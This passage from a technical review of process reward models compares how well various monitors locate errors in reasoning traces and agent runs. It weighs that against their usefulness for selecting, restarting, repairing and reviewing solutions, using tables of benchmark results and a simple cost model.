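In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions to a problem and a PRM picks one. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained PRMs on step labels from different sources and tested how well each one picked solutions and located errors. The best-of-8 column shows the share of problems solved, averaged over seven test sets.

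| Source of the step labels | Solutions in the training data | Best-of-8 | PROCESSBENCH F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations (public data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Sampled continuations (their own data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model's judgments | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

In the last three rows, the PRMs that located errors better were worse at picking solutions. But the differences in picking are small, and taking the most common of the eight answers solved 66.2%, more than any of the PRMs, so the table is weak evidence that good localization harms selection. It also shows that a PRM can be 16 points better at locating errors without being any better at picking solutions.

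Zhang and colleagues attribute the mismatch to best-of-N counting only final answers, which the generator sometimes gets right through faulty steps. A PRM that correctly rejects such a solution can score lower than one that accepts it. They also found that existing PRMs often give their lowest score to the step that states the final answer, which suggests that these PRMs have shifted from scoring the steps towards scoring the outcome.

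Newer PRMs show a similar mismatch. Jia and colleagues compared six training methods on one 7-billion-parameter model. Each PRM chose among 8, 32 or 64 solutions from three generators.

| Training method | PROCESSBENCH F1 | Best-of-N, average |
|---|---|---|
| LCA (their own) | 40.2 | 55.2% |
| PQM | 38.1 | 52.0% |
| ImplicitPRM | 32.5 | 49.6% |
| OmegaPRM | 30.8 | 46.1% |
| SCAN | 29.1 | 54.2% |
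| MathShepherd | 27.8 | 53.8% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. Without LCA it falls to −0.5, though neither figure is precise with so few PRMs. The comparison also mixes PRMs that score a whole solution by multiplying its step scores with PRMs that use the lowest step score.

In an ablation, Gan and colleagues keep the PRM's design fixed and change only its training data. The ablation also includes beam search, in which the PRM repeatedly selects which unfinished solutions to continue, and reinforcement learning with the PRM's step scores as rewards.

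| Training labels | PROCESSBENCH F1 | Best-of-N | Beam search | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps and final outcomes | 65.8 | 74.4% | 72.2% | 65.4% |
| Steps only | 58.3 | 72.0% | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| Final outcomes only | 56.2 | 74.2% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

The PRM trained only on step labels located errors slightly better than the one trained only on outcome labels, but did worse in all three uses. In beam search it was almost 10 points behind. One likely reason is that the step labels stop at the first error, so its training data included few late steps from wrong solutions. For best-of-N, Gan and colleagues score a solution by its final step alone, where such a PRM has the least training data. The PRM trained on both kinds of label was best in every column, so one PRM can be good at both localization and selection.

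Fan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 across 20 models between a model's accuracy at labelling steps in agent runs and its accuracy at judging whether the whole run succeeded. More capable models tend to be better at both tasks, so this correlation doesn't show that one skill improves the other.

Fan and colleagues' selection test on GAIA is more informative because it adds step labels while keeping the judge and the candidate runs the same. Adding step labels to the outcome verdict improved results for all five judges, by one to eight of the roughly 53 tasks. But the step criteria they describe are the number and proportion of steps labelled as good. Shuffling the labels within a run would change neither, so the gain can't be credited to knowing where the errors were.

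### Training from a located error

Better localization doesn't guarantee better training either. Gan and colleagues used PRM scores as rewards only when every sampled answer to a problem was wrong, since a model learns nothing from such a group in ordinary training on final answers. Ordinary training raised the model's average accuracy from 59.2% to 63.0%. Adding a conventional PRM trained on human step labels left it at 59.0%, slightly below where it began. Adding Qwen2.5-Math-PRM brought it to 63.3%, and adding their own PRM brought it to 65.4%, even though Qwen2.5-Math-PRM locates errors better than theirs does.

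These PRMs differ in many ways besides localization. A more direct test would keep the training method fixed and change only the step it works from. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. For each problem, the model being trained writes four fresh solutions and four new continuations of a failed solution, starting just before a chosen step. In one version the model picks that step by looking for its own first error, and in the other the step is random. Training then assigns credit or blame only to the new text, not to the part kept from the failed solution.

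Their theory describes the most that a perfect locator could add. Let p be the share of the situations the model reaches in which a different next step would be clearly better. If there is little to gain elsewhere, then

samples needed with random restarts ÷ samples needed with a perfect locator = 1/p²

guaranteed gain per update with a perfect locator ÷ guaranteed gain with random restarts = 1/(2p)

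If p is 0.2, a perfect locator needs 1/25 as many samples and has a guaranteed gain 2.5 times as large. The guarantees are lower bounds, so the actual advantage could be larger or smaller. A model looking for its own errors is also far from a perfect locator.

Restarting from the located step gave the best result on seven of ten tests with Qwen2.5-14B and six of ten with OLMo-3-7B. Random restarts did about as well as ordinary training. On coding problems, restarting from the located step reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than either alternative.

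Some of the gap on individual tests arises because training with random restarts sometimes fails badly. On a commonsense test, OLMo-3-7B scored 72.2% before training and averaged 74.8% after training with located restarts. After training with random restarts, it averaged 56.9%, and the standard deviation over three training runs was 25.7 points, so at least one run must have collapsed.

The localization was often wrong. Samanta and colleagues compared the located steps with the first error Claude Opus 4.5 identified in coding solutions averaging about 17 steps. Roughly half of the located steps were at or before that error, which leaves a clean prefix (one without the error). The rest came after it, so the model continued from a solution that was already faulty. At least one of the four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time from clean prefixes and 16.3% of the time from faulty ones.

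This is the best evidence here that localization itself improves training, but some of the benefit may come from restarting earlier, because the model's restarts clustered in the early middle of the solution while the random ones were spread evenly. To rule this out, the experiment would need a third version that picks random steps from the same early positions. The comparison of clean and faulty prefixes has a similar problem, because errors may be easier to find in problems that are also easier to fix.

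### Repairing a failed solution or run

The same approach can repair a solution without any training. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta and colleagues had eight models restart their own wrong solutions from the step before the located error. On average, restarts from error-free prefixes succeeded 2.7 times as often as restarts from prefixes containing an error. Their reference for the first error was a consensus of three Claude models, whose answers matched exactly in 68% of cases and were within one step of each other in 79%.

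They also changed how the models located errors. In one version, the models saw the solution as numbered steps and answered with a number. In the other, they saw the same solution as continuous text and answered with a quotation. Depending on the model, 36% to 90% of the restarts had a clean prefix with numbered steps, compared with 17% to 67% with continuous text. The models also corrected 34% more wrong solutions with numbered steps. We would expect this if better localization caused better repair, but the two versions also generate their new text differently, which could explain some of the difference.

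In those tests, an outside check identified the wrong solutions. When the models had to identify them without that check, they flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and did not flag 74.9% of right ones. The system fixed 10.8% of the solutions that began wrong and broke 3.9% of those that began right. A sound solution has no error to locate, so better localization can't keep the system from breaking it unless the monitor also gets better at detecting whether there is an error.

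For failed agent runs, SearchAuditBench grades the repair as well as the location. *SearchAuditor* describes a rule under which a repair counts only if the auditor names a step inside the tolerance span and also picks the right cause from six categories. A grading model then checks the repair against three to five requirements written by an expert, and the repair must meet all of them. The final score is

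end-to-end score = share of runs diagnosed correctly × share of those with a passing repair

With GPT-5.5, SearchAuditor diagnosed 38.1% of the runs correctly, and 84.8% of its repairs for those runs passed, for an end-to-end score of 32.3%. Repairs based on a wrong diagnosis earn no credit, even if the advice is sensible. The end-to-end score therefore can never exceed the diagnosis score, so a correlation between the two would be partly due to the scoring rule.

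Even under this rule, a method that locates errors more accurately can have a lower end-to-end score. AgentRx identified the exact step more often than all-at-once prompting with Claude Opus 4.8 (35.4% against 32.1%), but its end-to-end score was 12.4% against 20.2%. When the diagnosis was right, 46.4% of AgentRx's repairs passed, compared with 71.5% for all-at-once prompting.

A separate experiment tested whether the repairs work. Two agents attempted 335 questions from LiveBrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, and GPT-5.5 audited the runs that ended in a wrong answer. Each agent then resumed its failed runs from the step GPT-5.5 had flagged, with the repair added as a message.

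| What the agent received | Kimi-K2.6, 213 failed runs fixed | Quest-35B, 300 failed runs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh start from the question | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| A generic hint at SearchAuditor's step | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| All-at-once repair at its own step | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| AgentRx repair at its own step | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| SearchAuditor repair at its own step | 17.4% | 10.3% |

SearchAuditor's repairs raised Kimi-K2.6's overall accuracy from 34.0% to 45.1%, compared with 40.0% for a fresh start. The content of the repair mattered, not just its location. A generic hint inserted at the same step, telling the agent to reconsider its approach carefully, fixed 12 of Kimi-K2.6's runs, while the full repair fixed 37.

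The location may still have mattered. The agent never received SearchAuditor's advice at a different step or at the start of a new run, so the table can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of where it was given. GPT-5.5's help alone doesn't explain the gain, because GPT-5.5 also wrote the repairs for all-at-once prompting and AgentRx. Those repairs did no better than a fresh start, except that AgentRx led by one run with Quest-35B.

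Locating an error while the agent is still working could also save effort. In SearchAuditBench, the agents made an average of 16.7 tool calls and generated 47.1% of their tokens after the critical step. To save that work, a monitor would have to recognise the error as it happened, which is harder than auditing a finished run that is known to have failed.

### Showing a reviewer where to look

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReasonDiag, a tool that marks suspect sentences in a reasoning trace, shows the evidence against them and draws links to the later steps that depend on them. Sixteen people used it to diagnose two traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. One participant said that finding the root cause still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

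The ratings show that people liked ReasonDiag, but not that it made them faster or more accurate, because everyone used it and the study had no comparison group reading the plain text. A better test would give some reviewers the right location, some a location several steps late and some an alarm with no location, then compare how many errors they found and how long they took. The late group would show whether reviewers trust a mark too much, as some of the translation reviewers did with planted error marks.

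Chen and colleagues also measured ReasonDiag's accuracy on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences. It had a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.31, compared with 0.66 and 0.43 for GPT-5 with a simpler prompt. They prefer the higher recall because a missed error may force the reader to search the whole trace, whereas a false alarm only adds one sentence to check.

As a rough estimate from those averages, for every ten errors ReasonDiag would raise about 26 flags and catch eight of the errors, while the simpler prompt would raise about 15 flags and catch between six and seven. With ReasonDiag, the reviewer checks nearly eight more sentences for each additional error found. The extra checking is worthwhile when a missed error is dangerous, but not when it hardly matters.

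### What a misplaced flag costs

We can compare the four monitors on the coat problem by putting a cost on their mistakes. Let w be the cost of one step of wasted or extra work, and e the cost of one mistake that gets through. The simplest version for each use is:

- **Choosing:** a selector that rejects any flagged solution rejects this one whichever monitor it uses, so the location has no effect on the cost.
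- **Restarting, for repair or training:** the system restarts from the first flagged step. A flag that is too early costs w for each sound step it discards before the first error, and a flag that is too late costs e because the error stays.
- **Rewarding each step:** a sound step that the monitor flags costs w, and a faulty step that it misses costs e.
- **Review:** each flagged step costs w to read, and each of the two separate errors that the reviewer doesn't find costs e.

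For review, we assume that the reviewer checks every flagged step and nothing else, and that flags on steps 6 and 7 are enough to reveal the false percentage rule.

| Monitor | Restart | Step rewards | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (flags 5) | 0 | 3e | w + e |
| B (flags 6, 7) | e | 2e | 2w + e |
| C (flags 5, 7, 10) | 0 | e | 3w |
| D (flags 4 to 12) | w | 5w | 9w |

If mistakes cost more than work (e = 10, w = 1), monitor A's review cost is 1 + 10 = 11 and D's is 9 × 1 = 9. If work costs more than mistakes (e = 1, w = 10), A's review cost is still 10 + 1 = 11, but D's rises to 9 × 10 = 90.

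| Monitor | Restart, mistakes expensive | Restart, work expensive | Rewards, mistakes expensive | Rewards, work expensive | Review, mistakes expensive | Review, work expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 30 | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 20 | 2 | 12 | 21 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 30 |
| D | 1 | 10 | 5 | 50 | 9 | 90 |

For review, the order from best to worst changes from C, D, A, B to A, B, C, D. Monitor C is better than A whenever missing an error is worse than having to read two steps, and even D is better than A once missing an error is worse than having to read eight. For step rewards, D goes from best to worst. Ranking the monitors by step-level F1 gives C, B, D, A, which matches none of the six columns.

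First-error match better predicts how much work a restart wastes, since it gives full marks to A and C, whose restarts waste none. But it gives both B and D a score of zero, although one wastes ten times as much work as the other. Which is worse depends on the task. Regenerating a correct line of algebra takes little compute, so D's early flag does little harm there. An agent, however, may have sent an email or deleted a file in the step it repeats, and Fan and colleagues point out that such actions often can't be undone.

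A late flag also does not always lead to failure, since some continuations from a faulty prefix still succeeded in the coding experiment by Samanta and colleagues.

Always restarting from step 1 is a useful baseline for restart costs because it requires no reading of the reasoning. In the coat problem, it discards four sound steps and never keeps the error, so its restart cost is 4w. When mistakes are heavily penalized, that is 4, compared with 10 for monitor B. A monitor that is usually one step late can therefore be worse than no localization. In the LiveBrowseComp test, a fresh start beat most of the guided repairs.
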